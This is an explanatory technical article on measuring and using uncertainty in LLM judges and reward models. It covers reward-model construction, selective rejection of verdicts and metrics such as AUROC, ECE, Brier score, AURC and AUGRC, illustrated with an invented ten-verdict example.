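# Uncertainty quantification for LLM judges and reward models: rejecting unreliable judgements and measuring the benefit

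## Judges, reward models and the option to reject a judgement

Language models produce far more text than people can check, so developers use other models for much of the checking. Some of these evaluators are judges, which are language models prompted to assess another model's output by giving a verdict, a score or a preference between two answers. Others are reward models, which developers train to score outputs, usually on human preferences, and then use in further training or to pick the best of several answers. Both make mistakes. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calls the failures silent because nothing in the output distinguishes a bad verdict from a good one. Uncertainty quantification tries to distinguish them by giving each judgement a number that is higher when the judgement is more likely to be wrong. Users can then discard the most doubtful judgements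 and keep the rest.

Evaluators' error rates depend heavily on the material. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) compares evaluators on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which test whether an evaluator picks the better of two answers. Random guessing would score about 50%. InternLM2-20B-Reward, an older open reward model, scored 90.2% on RewardBench and 68.3% on RM-Bench. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 49.7% on one part of RM-Bench, no better than chance.

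### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general language model with a prompt. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a maths problem, the solution so far and the next step, and asked whether that step contained an error. The judge had to end its reply with "yes" or "no", and that last word is the verdict, the judge's decision on one item. With other prompts, a judge gives a mark out of ten or picks the better of two answers. A prompted judge is easy to set up because it needs no preference data.

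A scalar reward model outputs only a number. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes building the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way.

The training data for such a model are comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If answers $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a person prefers $i$ is

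$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores, or $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ for short. It turns any gap into a probability, and a gap of zero gives 0.5.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ is the score of the other one. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, its probability of being chosen is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

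Only the difference between reward-model scores matters. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so scores of 2 and 1 mean the same as scores of 102 and 101. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. A single score therefore gives neither a verdict nor a measure of confidence. A verdict requires two scores, and the gap between them is the natural first estimate of confidence.

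A pairwise preference model reads both answers at once. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) defines the task as predicting a label $l \in \{A, B\}$ for the better of two responses, $y_A$ and $y_B$, to a query $q$. Unlike a scalar model, whose scores always put answers in one consistent order, a pairwise model can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. It can also change its verdict when the same two answers swap places. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this fault, known as position bias, among the weaknesses of AI-generated feedback.

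The literature classifies these models in ways that don't match the names above. Surveys such as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) call a model discriminative if it outputs only a scalar and generative if it produces its assessment as text or as a predicted word. They separately distinguish models that assess one answer at a time (pointwise) from those that assess answers in pairs.

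Evaluators also differ in how much of an answer each score covers. An outcome reward model assesses only the result. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) traces scalar models of whole responses to work by Cobbe and colleagues in 2021, who trained verifiers on school maths problems. A process reward model assesses each step. In the notation of *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), step $t$ gets a score between 0 and 1, $r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$, where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ are the steps through step $t$, and $f_\theta$ is the learned scoring function. Developers want step scores because an outcome score also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. To score a whole solution, Ye and colleagues multiply the step scores together. Eight steps at 0.95 each give 0.66, so a long solution can get a low score even when every step scores high.

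Finally, there is the generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning before it decides. The written critique is meant to reveal errors that an immediate verdict misses. Ye and colleagues found that reasoning first lowered their judge's accuracy but raised its F1 score. The judge, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, gave the right verdict on 83.8% of 1,152 solution steps when it answered immediately and on 77.4% when it reasoned first. But only 11.2% of the steps contained an error, and the judge mostly answered "no" (no error) when it answered immediately. Always answering "no" would have been about 89% accurate without finding any errors. F1, which gives no credit for correctly passing a sound step, was 0.40 with reasoning and 0.35 without.

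Developers can turn a generative model back into a scalar one by using the probability of its predicted preference word as the score. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models ranked answers much better than discriminative models trained on the same data, but lost most of that lead when these probabilities were used as rewards in reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to generative models learning to compare answers rather than place them on a scale. If this is correct, a model can choose well between answers even when the probability of its choice is a poor measure of their quality, and that probability may also be an unreliable measure of confidence.

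### The answer and the verdict

A judge's uncertainty score should predict whether the judge's verdict is wrong, whatever the quality of the answer. Badshah and colleagues use $e^*$ for the true correctness of the answer, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and $v$ for the judge's verdict on the same scale. The score should therefore predict the failure indicator $W = \mathbf{1}[v \neq e^*]$, which is 1 when the verdict is wrong. For example, if a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the judge marks the answer incorrect, $e^*$ and $v$ are both 0, so the verdict is right and $W = 0$.

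Process reward models make it easy to confuse a low reward with an uncertain verdict, because the reward is itself a probability. Ye and colleagues define a step's reward as the probability that the model assigns to "no error", and the verdict as the more probable label. A reward of 0.03 is therefore a verdict that the step contains an error, with a confidence of 0.97. The verdict is uncertain when the reward is near 0.5, so discarding steps in that range removes unreliable verdicts. Discarding low-reward steps instead filters out the steps that the model judges to be wrong.

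The reference label $e^*$ is the human or ground-truth label against which a verdict counts as right or wrong, and its source is sometimes open to dispute. Badshah and colleagues derive it by comparing each answer with a known one in three ways: by exact match, by word overlap above a cut-off, and by asking a separate language model whether the two mean the same. If the known answer is "New York City" and the model wrote "NYC", exact match labels the answer "incorrect", and a judge that accepted it is counted as mistaken.

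Step labels raise a harder problem because different labelling methods measure different things. Human annotators mark whether a step is correct. To save that labour, some developers continue the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right final answer. Pan and colleagues stress that these quantities can differ, since the first measures whether the reasoning so far is sound and the second measures how likely the solution is to succeed. A mistake that later steps tend to repair is an error by the first standard but nearly harmless by the second, so the same verdict can be right or wrong depending on how the labels were made.

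Verdicts can also go wrong because of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the judge's lack of knowledge, for example of a theorem that its training data did not cover. Better training or more evidence can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real disagreement in the labels, as when two careful readers prefer different essays, and a better judge would still face it.

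### Rejecting a verdict

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer comes from character recognition. The bibliography VisionBib, in *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, credits a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow with introducing rejection into classification. According to Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) in *ECUASn*, Chow's system assigned a penalty to each rejection and each error, and chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

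The formulation in terms of risk and coverage comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a selective classifier as a pair: an ordinary classifier, and a selection function that settles whether to use its output. For a judge, the simplest selection function compares an uncertainty score $U$ with a threshold $t$. The user accepts the verdict if $U \le t$ and rejects it otherwise. Two numbers then describe the outcome:

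$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(U \le t), \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = P(v \neq e^* \mid U \le t).$$

Coverage is the share of verdicts accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted verdicts. If $m$ of $n$ labelled verdicts are accepted and $w$ of those are wrong, coverage is $m/n$ and selective risk is $w/m$. At full coverage, selective risk equals the judge's ordinary error rate. Badshah and colleagues call selective risk the false discovery rate.

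Neither number means much alone. El-Yaniv and Wiener observe that a classifier can avoid all risk by rejecting everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), therefore aim to accept as much as possible while keeping risk within a tolerable limit set in advance.

The 2010 definitions apply to judges, but the theory around them is harder to transfer. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a noise-free setting, in which some classifier gets every label right, and this assumption does not hold for judging essays. They also found that, if the aim is to make no errors at all, the best selection rule in that setting rejects any input on which the classifiers that fit the training data disagree, rather than thresholding a confidence score. Thresholding is the common heuristic, and its value depends on how good the score is. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser,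 2025) distinguishes uncertainty quantification, which is the estimate, from selective prediction, which is the action based on it. Selective prediction can fail because the threshold is badly chosen, even when the score is good, or because the score is unrelated to errors, in which case no threshold will help.

### Ten verdicts

In an invented example, a judge reads ten solution steps and marks each one 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it does not. The table lists the verdicts from most to least confident. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the confidence, so accepting verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.70 means setting $t = 0.30$.

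| Step | Verdict | Truth | Confidence | Verdict is | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | right | accept |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | right | accept |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | right | accept |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | right | accept |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | wrong | accept |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | right | accept |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | right | accept |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | wrong | accept |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | right | reject |
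| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | wrong | reject |

Seven of the ten verdicts are right, so without rejection the error rate is 0.30. The verdict and the step it judges need separate columns because the judge can be right about a faulty step, as it is for steps 3 and 7.

The threshold of 0.70 accepts eight of the ten verdicts, two of them wrong, so coverage is 8/10 = 0.80 and selective risk is 2/8 = 0.25. This is a modest gain, and the threshold rejects a right verdict (step 9) as well as a wrong one (step 10). The remaining errors are a false alarm at step 8 and a missed error at step 5. Raising the threshold to 0.78 removes the false alarm, reducing coverage to 0.70 and selective risk to 1/7, or about 0.14. The missed error is harder to remove because the judge was 92% confident in that verdict. A threshold of 0.93 removes it and reduces selective risk to zero, but accepts only four verdicts, and three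 of the six it rejects are right.

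## Measuring whether uncertainty separates right verdicts from wrong ones

Each threshold tried on the ten verdicts gave a different error rate, and none of those rates describes the confidence scores as a whole. Researchers describe the scores by their discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right verdicts above wrong ones. Calibration is how well the scores work as probabilities. If they are calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.80 are right. Scores can be good on one measure and useless on the other. Rejection depends mainly on discrimination, because a threshold simply rejects the verdicts ranked below some point.

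### AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with half credit for ties. If $c_R$ and $c_W$ are the two confidences,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_R > c_W) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_R = c_W).$$

On real data, AUROC is the fraction of right-wrong pairs in which the right verdict has the higher confidence. The ten verdicts include seven right ones and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. Four right verdicts have higher confidence than the wrong one at step 5 (0.92), six have higher confidence than the one at step 8 (0.75), and all seven have higher confidence than the one at step 10 (0.55). That makes 17 of the 21 pairs, so AUROC is 0.81.

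The ROC curve plots the share of right verdicts accepted against the share of wrong verdicts accepted as the threshold falls. Each right verdict moves the curve up by 1/7, and each wrong one moves it sideways by 1/3. The sideways moves happen at heights of 4/7, 6/7 and 1, so the area under the curve is again 1/3 × (4/7 + 6/7 + 1) = 17/21.

An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores order the verdicts no better than chance. Rejection then removes right and wrong verdicts in proportion, so the error rate doesn't change. Below 0.5, wrong verdicts tend to have higher confidence than right ones, and rejecting the least confident verdicts raises the error rate among the rest. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports AUROCs this low, from 0.325 to 0.494, for three Qwen3.5 models that checked claims and summaries against source texts. The confidence score was the probability of the answer word.

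Reversing such a score raises its AUROC from 0.325 to 0.675, but this helps only if the AUROC is also below 0.5 on the other tasks where the score is used. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured an AUROC of 0.457 for the token probabilities of a Mistral-7B judge on chatbot answers and 0.613 for the same judge on summaries. Reversing the score because of the first result would have lowered the second to 0.387.

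AUROC is also imprecise when a judge makes few errors. Qi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.902 for a GPT-5.4-mini judge that was right on 99.6% of 471 items, so the figure is based on about two wrong verdicts.

Readers should also check what a reported AUROC measures. *VERA* (2026) measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, as rejection requires. Other papers use AUROC for how well a judge's score separates good answers from bad ones. A plain "yes" or "no" gives a valid AUROC for that purpose, but *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that it produces many ties and discards most of the ranking information in the probability the judge assigns to that word.

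### AUPRC and the choice of positive class

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, requires choosing which verdicts to call positive. If the right verdicts are positive, then at a given threshold, precision is the share of accepted verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of right verdicts that are accepted. Average precision, a common approximation to the area, is the mean of the precision values at each positive item. In the ranked list of ten verdicts, precision at the seven right ones is 1, 1, 1, 1, 5/6, 6/7 and 7/9, which averages 0.92.

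That is higher than 0.81, but the two figures have different baselines. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the accepted verdicts are a random sample, so their expected precision at every threshold is the overall share of positives, which is 0.70 here. The area under the curve is then also 0.70. If the wrong verdicts are the positives instead, counting from the least confident end gives precisions of 1, 2/3 and 1/2, which average 0.72 against a baseline of 0.30. Both calculations use the same scores and verdicts, so an AUPRC is nearly impossible to interpret without its positive class and base rate.

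Papers differ on whether right or wrong verdicts are the positive class. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), which covers pairwise judging, defines precision as correctness, so right verdicts are positive. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) puts wrong answers in class 1 when setting thresholds, so recall is the share of errors caught. When errors are the positive class, a worse model can get a higher AUPRC, because AUPRC rises both when error detection improves and when there are more errors to detect (*Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, 2019).

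AUROC does not depend on the mix of right and wrong verdicts in this way. Duplicating each of the three wrong verdicts leaves AUROC at 0.81 (34 of 42 pairs in the right order), while average precision for the right verdicts drops from 0.92 to 0.87. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) gives this stability as a reason to prefer AUROC when comparing across datasets. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects the objection that AUROC is misleading when one class is rare, because the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves measure different things. But it adds that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because AUROC ignores the consequences of mistakes.

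### Calibration error and the Brier score

The ten verdicts have a mean confidence of 0.846, but only 70% of them are right, so the judge is overconfident by about 0.15 on average. Expected calibration error, or ECE, makes the same comparison within narrower ranges of confidence. It sorts $n$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

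Here acc is the share of verdicts in the bin that are right, and conf is the mean confidence of all verdicts in the bin. ECE in the example is 0.236 with ten equal-width bins but 0.146 with five, because overconfident verdicts now share bins with underconfident ones and the gaps partly cancel. Ten items are far too few for a real estimate, but ECE still depends on the bins when there is more data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that ECE can jump when a confidence value changes slightly.

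The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

In the example it is about 0.189, and the confident mistake at step 5 contributes nearly half of that. Lower is better. The expected score is lowest when each confidence equals the true probability that the verdict is right, which makes this measure a strictly proper scoring rule, unlike ECE.

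To see why this matters, give all ten verdicts a confidence of 0.70. They fall into one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so ECE is exactly zero. Yet the score is useless for rejection. Every pair is a tie, AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold accepts either all the verdicts or none. The Brier score notices a difference, rising from 0.189 to 0.210. A standard decomposition, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends as an alternative to ECE, shows where the increase comes from. If $a(c)$ is the accuracy among verdicts with confidence $c$, and $\bar{a}$ is the overall accuracy, then

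$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-a(c))^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(c)-\bar{a})^2\bigr] + \bar{a}(1-\bar{a}).$$

The first term measures miscalibration. The middle term improves the score when confidence sorts verdicts into groups with different accuracies, and the last term depends only on how often the judge is right. If the judge is right 70% of the time and its confidence is always 0.70, the first two terms are zero and the score is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$.

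Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this trick on a real image classifier by replacing every confidence with the classifier's accuracy on held-out data. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, well below the 2.59% that a standard correction achieved, and accuracy stayed at 85.14%. The Brier score, on the same scale, worsened from 22.73 to 27.51. Reporting only accuracy and ECE would have made the constant confidence look like the best method.

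In the *SCOPE* experiments, Llama-3.1-70B chose the better answer in pairs from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot conversations with human preferences, and agreed with the human choice 75.5% of the time. Badshah and colleagues compared two confidence scores for these verdicts: the probability of the chosen letter, and verbalised confidence, a number the judge outputs when asked how confident it is.

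| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC | AUPRC (right verdicts positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.185 | 0.741 | 0.887 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.096 | 0.484 | 0.761 |
| Uninformative baseline | – | 0.5 | 0.755 |

Verbalised confidence ranks the verdicts no better than chance, and its AUPRC is almost equal to the base rate, so rejecting verdicts by this score would be about as effective as rejecting them at random. Yet anyone who chose by ECE would pick it, because its calibration error is about half that of the other score. Both scores belong to the same verdicts, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the result.

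Token probability has the opposite fault. It ranks verdicts fairly well, but its values overstate the chance that a verdict is right. If it were calibrated, accepting only verdicts with a probability of at least 0.90 would mean that at most 10% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. On MT-Bench, this rule accepted 80.9% of the judge's verdicts, and 18.4% of those were wrong.

### What recalibration can repair

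Of the two faults, poor calibration is the easier to fix. Given some labelled verdicts, developers can fit a function that converts each confidence into a more realistic one. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the confidence by a number $T$. Platt scaling multiplies them by a slope $a$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$g_T(c) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad g_{a,b}(c) = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr),$$

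where $\text{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Setting $T=2$ takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 0.75, or 3 to 1. On the ten verdicts, this has the following effect:

| Confidence | Mean | ECE (ten bins) | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.846 | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.81 |
| Temperature scaling, $T=2$ | 0.737 | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.81 |
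| Constant 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

AUROC stays the same because the function is strictly increasing. If one verdict had higher confidence than another before scaling, it still does afterwards, and ties remain ties, so the count over pairs can't change. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this and demonstrate it on judges that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted each correction on one task and tested it on another, in 448 combinations. Temperature scaling reduced average ECE from 0.393 to 0.281, while AUROC stayed at 0.611.

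The threshold has to be adjusted when the scores are rescaled. After scaling with $T=2$, a threshold of 0.70 accepts six of the ten verdicts instead of eight. Afrin and Shihab kept a threshold of 0.5 while applying Platt scaling fitted on other tasks, and coverage fell from 0.74 to 0.37.

Recalibration can change AUROC when it ties or reorders scores. In Platt scaling, a slope of zero makes every score equal, and a negative slope reverses their order. Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a smooth curve, which creates ties wherever the function is flat. Platt scaling can also reorder verdicts if developers apply it to the probability of "yes" before computing confidence, because a positive constant $b$ raises confidence in every "yes" and lowers it in every "no".

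Temperature scaling doesn't change the confidence ranking of verdicts from a judge with two options, because confidence depends only on the gap between two internal scores. With more options, the ranking can change. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC across 523 image classifiers with many classes. The same could happen with a judge that gives marks out of ten.

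No such function can add information that the score lacks. Qi and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1-mini wrote its verdicts in a structured format, at least 99.4% of the token probabilities on public benchmarks were above 0.999. They conclude that Platt scaling would have almost no variation to use.

### Comparing two judges

AUROC is a fair way to compare two confidence scores for the same verdicts, but a poor way to choose between two judges, because each judge's AUROC depends on its own errors. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) go further in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They argue that AUROCs from different models are not comparable at all, because each model creates its own classification problem.

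The ten verdicts show how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose a second judge gives the same confidences but gets step 10 right. It makes one fewer error, and its error rate is equal or lower at every threshold. Yet its AUROC is 0.63 instead of 0.81, because the error it corrected was the one with the lowest confidence. Only 10 of its 16 pairs are in order.

Badshah and colleagues report results for Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on MT-Bench. Taking the majority of five sampled verdicts gave 84.3% accuracy, but agreement among the samples was a bad confidence score, with an AUROC of 0.413. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the two answers gave 73.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.685. To keep errors below 15%, the order-averaging judge had to reject 44% of the comparisons, while the voting judge had an error rate of 15.7% without rejecting any. The voting judge is therefore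 the better choice for a user who can accept that rate, despite its lower AUROC, but a user who needs 10% would do better with the order-averaging judge, which reached that target on about a quarter of the comparisons.

Galil and colleagues defend comparing models by AUROC because it sets accuracy aside, so researchers can study confidence scores separately from the models' ability. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that a system can avoid undetected errors either by making fewer errors or by catching more of them, and that AUROC measures only the catching. Both positions are reasonable, but someone choosing a judge needs to know how many errors will remain after rejection, which requires measuring accuracy and ranking together.

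## Rejection curves, Rejection-F1 and the areas under them

A rejection curve shows how often the accepted verdicts are right at every confidence threshold, so it reflects both the judge's accuracy and the quality of its confidence scores. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) proposed such curves in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* for classifiers that predict disease from gene activity. They found that the best classifier without rejection is not always the best with it, contrary to what researchers had assumed. In one simulated dataset, a support vector machine was right about 87% of the time and a random forest about 85%, but when each rejected half of its cases, the random forest was more accurate.

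### Drawing the curves

Both curves start with the verdicts sorted from most to least confident. Accuracy is computed for the first verdict alone, then for the first two, and so on. An accuracy-rejection curve plots this accuracy against the share of verdicts rejected. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, which is 1 minus the accuracy, against the share kept, so it contains the same information. The table shows this calculation for the ten verdicts, and its last column shows the risk if all three wrong verdicts had been the least confident ones.

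| Verdicts kept | Wrong among them | Accuracy | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A user who needs 85% accuracy can use the curve to find the largest number of verdicts that meets it, which is seven. A user who has time to recheck two verdicts by hand keeps the other eight, which are 75% accurate.

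The curve is jagged because rejecting more verdicts sometimes raises the risk. Keeping eight verdicts instead of nine discards a correct one and raises the risk from 0.22 to 0.25. If the confidences equalled the true probabilities of being correct and the data were unlimited, the risk would never rise as the user rejected more.

Drawing a rejection curve requires a score that can be thresholded at many values. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) notes that a classifier with built-in rejection may need retraining for each new rejection rate. A judge whose prompt allows the answer "unsure" has a similar limitation, because it yields only one point on the graph.

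### Areas and their baselines

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, reduces the curve to one number. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, compute it as the average selective risk over all thresholds. If $w_k$ is the number of wrong verdicts among the $k$ most confident,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{w_k}{k}.$$

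The AURC for the ten verdicts is 0.128 (lower is better). The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), averaged over the same points, is 0.872 (higher is better). According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), AURC estimates the error rate a user would face if the target coverage were drawn uniformly at random.

An AURC of 0.128 means little without baselines. Rejecting at random leaves the expected error rate unchanged, so the random baseline is 0.30. The perfect-ranking baseline is the average of the table's last column, 0.065. For a large sample with error rate $r$, Geifman and colleagues approximate this baseline by

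$$\text{AURC}^* \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

For an image classifier with an error rate of 0.29 on 10,000 test images, the exact value was 0.04802 and the approximation was 0.04800. With only ten verdicts, the approximation gives 0.050 when the exact value is 0.065, so small test sets need the exact sum.

Excess AURC is AURC minus the perfect-ranking baseline. It is 0.063 for the ten verdicts. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of the judge's accuracy, but only partly does so. A judge that is right 95% of the time and has random confidence scores gets an excess AURC of about 0.049, which looks better than 0.063 even though the scores for the ten verdicts are informative.

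The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, uses both baselines. It gives the share of the possible improvement over random rejection that the scores achieve:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}}-\text{AURC}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}}-\text{AURC}^*}.$$

The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. For the ten verdicts, it is (0.300 − 0.128)/(0.300 − 0.065) = 0.73. Some papers instead report normalised AURC, which is 1 minus this ratio.

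Normalising makes it easier to compare confidence scores but harder to compare judges. The second judge, which got step 10 right but had a lower AUROC, has a better AURC than the first (0.118 against 0.128), as it should with one error fewer. But its PRR is worse (0.48 against 0.73), for the same reason that its AUROC is lower. The raw area is therefore the right measure for choosing between judges, while either area works for choosing between confidence scores for the same verdicts.

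Like AUROC, these areas do not measure calibration. Estienne and colleagues regard this as a major flaw and address it with metrics based on the costs of errors and rejections.

### How much one confident error counts

AURC gives errors very unequal weights. A wrong verdict at position $i$ in the ranking is among the $k$ most confident for every $k$ from $i$ to $n$, and it adds $1/k$ to the selective risk each time. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is therefore a weighted error rate, where an error at position $i$ has the weight

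$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{i+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}.$$

The weights average 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate adjusted to count errors more heavily when confidence is higher. Among ten verdicts, the most confident has a weight of 2.93 and the least confident 0.10. The errors at positions 5, 8 and 10 have weights of 0.85, 0.34 and 0.10. Their sum is 1.28, which divided by ten gives the AURC of 0.128. In a large sample the weight is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the share of verdicts with higher confidence, so the weight grows without limit towards the top of the ranking.

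Traub and colleagues object that this overweights confident errors. They accept selective risk as a measure at one chosen threshold. Their complaint is about averaging it over thresholds, because at low coverage a single error is divided by a very small number. They propose generalised risk, which divides the accepted errors by the number of all verdicts, including the rejected ones:

$$\text{generalised risk}(t) = P(v \neq e^*,\ U \le t) = \text{coverage}(t) \times \text{selective risk}(t).$$

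The area under this curve is AUGRC. Each error then counts roughly in proportion to its position from the bottom of the ranking, so an error at the very top weighs about twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC also depends on accuracy $a$ and AUROC in a simple way:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

For the ten verdicts, this is 0.190 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.085. Random scores would give $(1-a)/2$, or 0.15, and a perfect ranking would leave only the last term, 0.045. The value is the share of all verdicts that are wrong and accepted, averaged over coverage. It is also half the probability that, when two verdicts are drawn at random, both are wrong or the only wrong one has the higher confidence.

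The formula guarantees that AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. AURC doesn't have this property. In another invented example, two judges each give ten verdicts:

| Judge | Positions of wrong verdicts | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| B | 4, 5 and 6 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

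Judge A is more accurate and ranks its verdicts better than the other judge, yet it has the worse AURC because its most confident verdict is wrong. Traub and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared two confidence methods on a standard set of small images. It was largely due to a few confident errors among the 446 made by the more accurate method, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

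The effect of wrong labels matters especially for judges, whose reference labels are often debatable. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 50 of them wrong, and its confidence ranks every correct verdict above every wrong one. Its AURC is about 0.0013. If its most confident verdict is right but the reference label is mistaken, AURC rises by 0.0075, to nearly seven times its former value. AUGRC rises from 0.00125 to about 0.00225, a much smaller increase than AURC's but still large for one bad label.

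For a user who plans to keep only the most confident tenth of the verdicts, the selective risk at 10% coverage is the most direct measure. AURC gives errors among those verdicts more weight than AUGRC does, which suits this user, but it also averages over every other coverage. AUGRC is the safer choice for general comparisons between judges, since a better judge can't get a worse result just because of where one error falls.

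The choice of curve also affects PRR. If PRR is computed from the generalised risk curve instead of the selective one, it equals $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$. For the ten verdicts, this gives 0.62 instead of 0.73. PRR should therefore be reported with the curve used to compute it.

### Rejection-F1 and AU-F1C

All the measures so far treat a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Ye and colleagues chose F1 because only 11.2% of their steps were faulty, so calling every step correct would be 88.9% accurate but have an F1 of zero. With faulty steps as the positive class,

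$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ (true positives) counts the faulty steps that the judge flagged, $FP$ (false positives) the sound steps that it flagged, and $FN$ (false negatives) the faulty steps that it passed. True negatives, the sound steps that it passed, don't appear in the formula.

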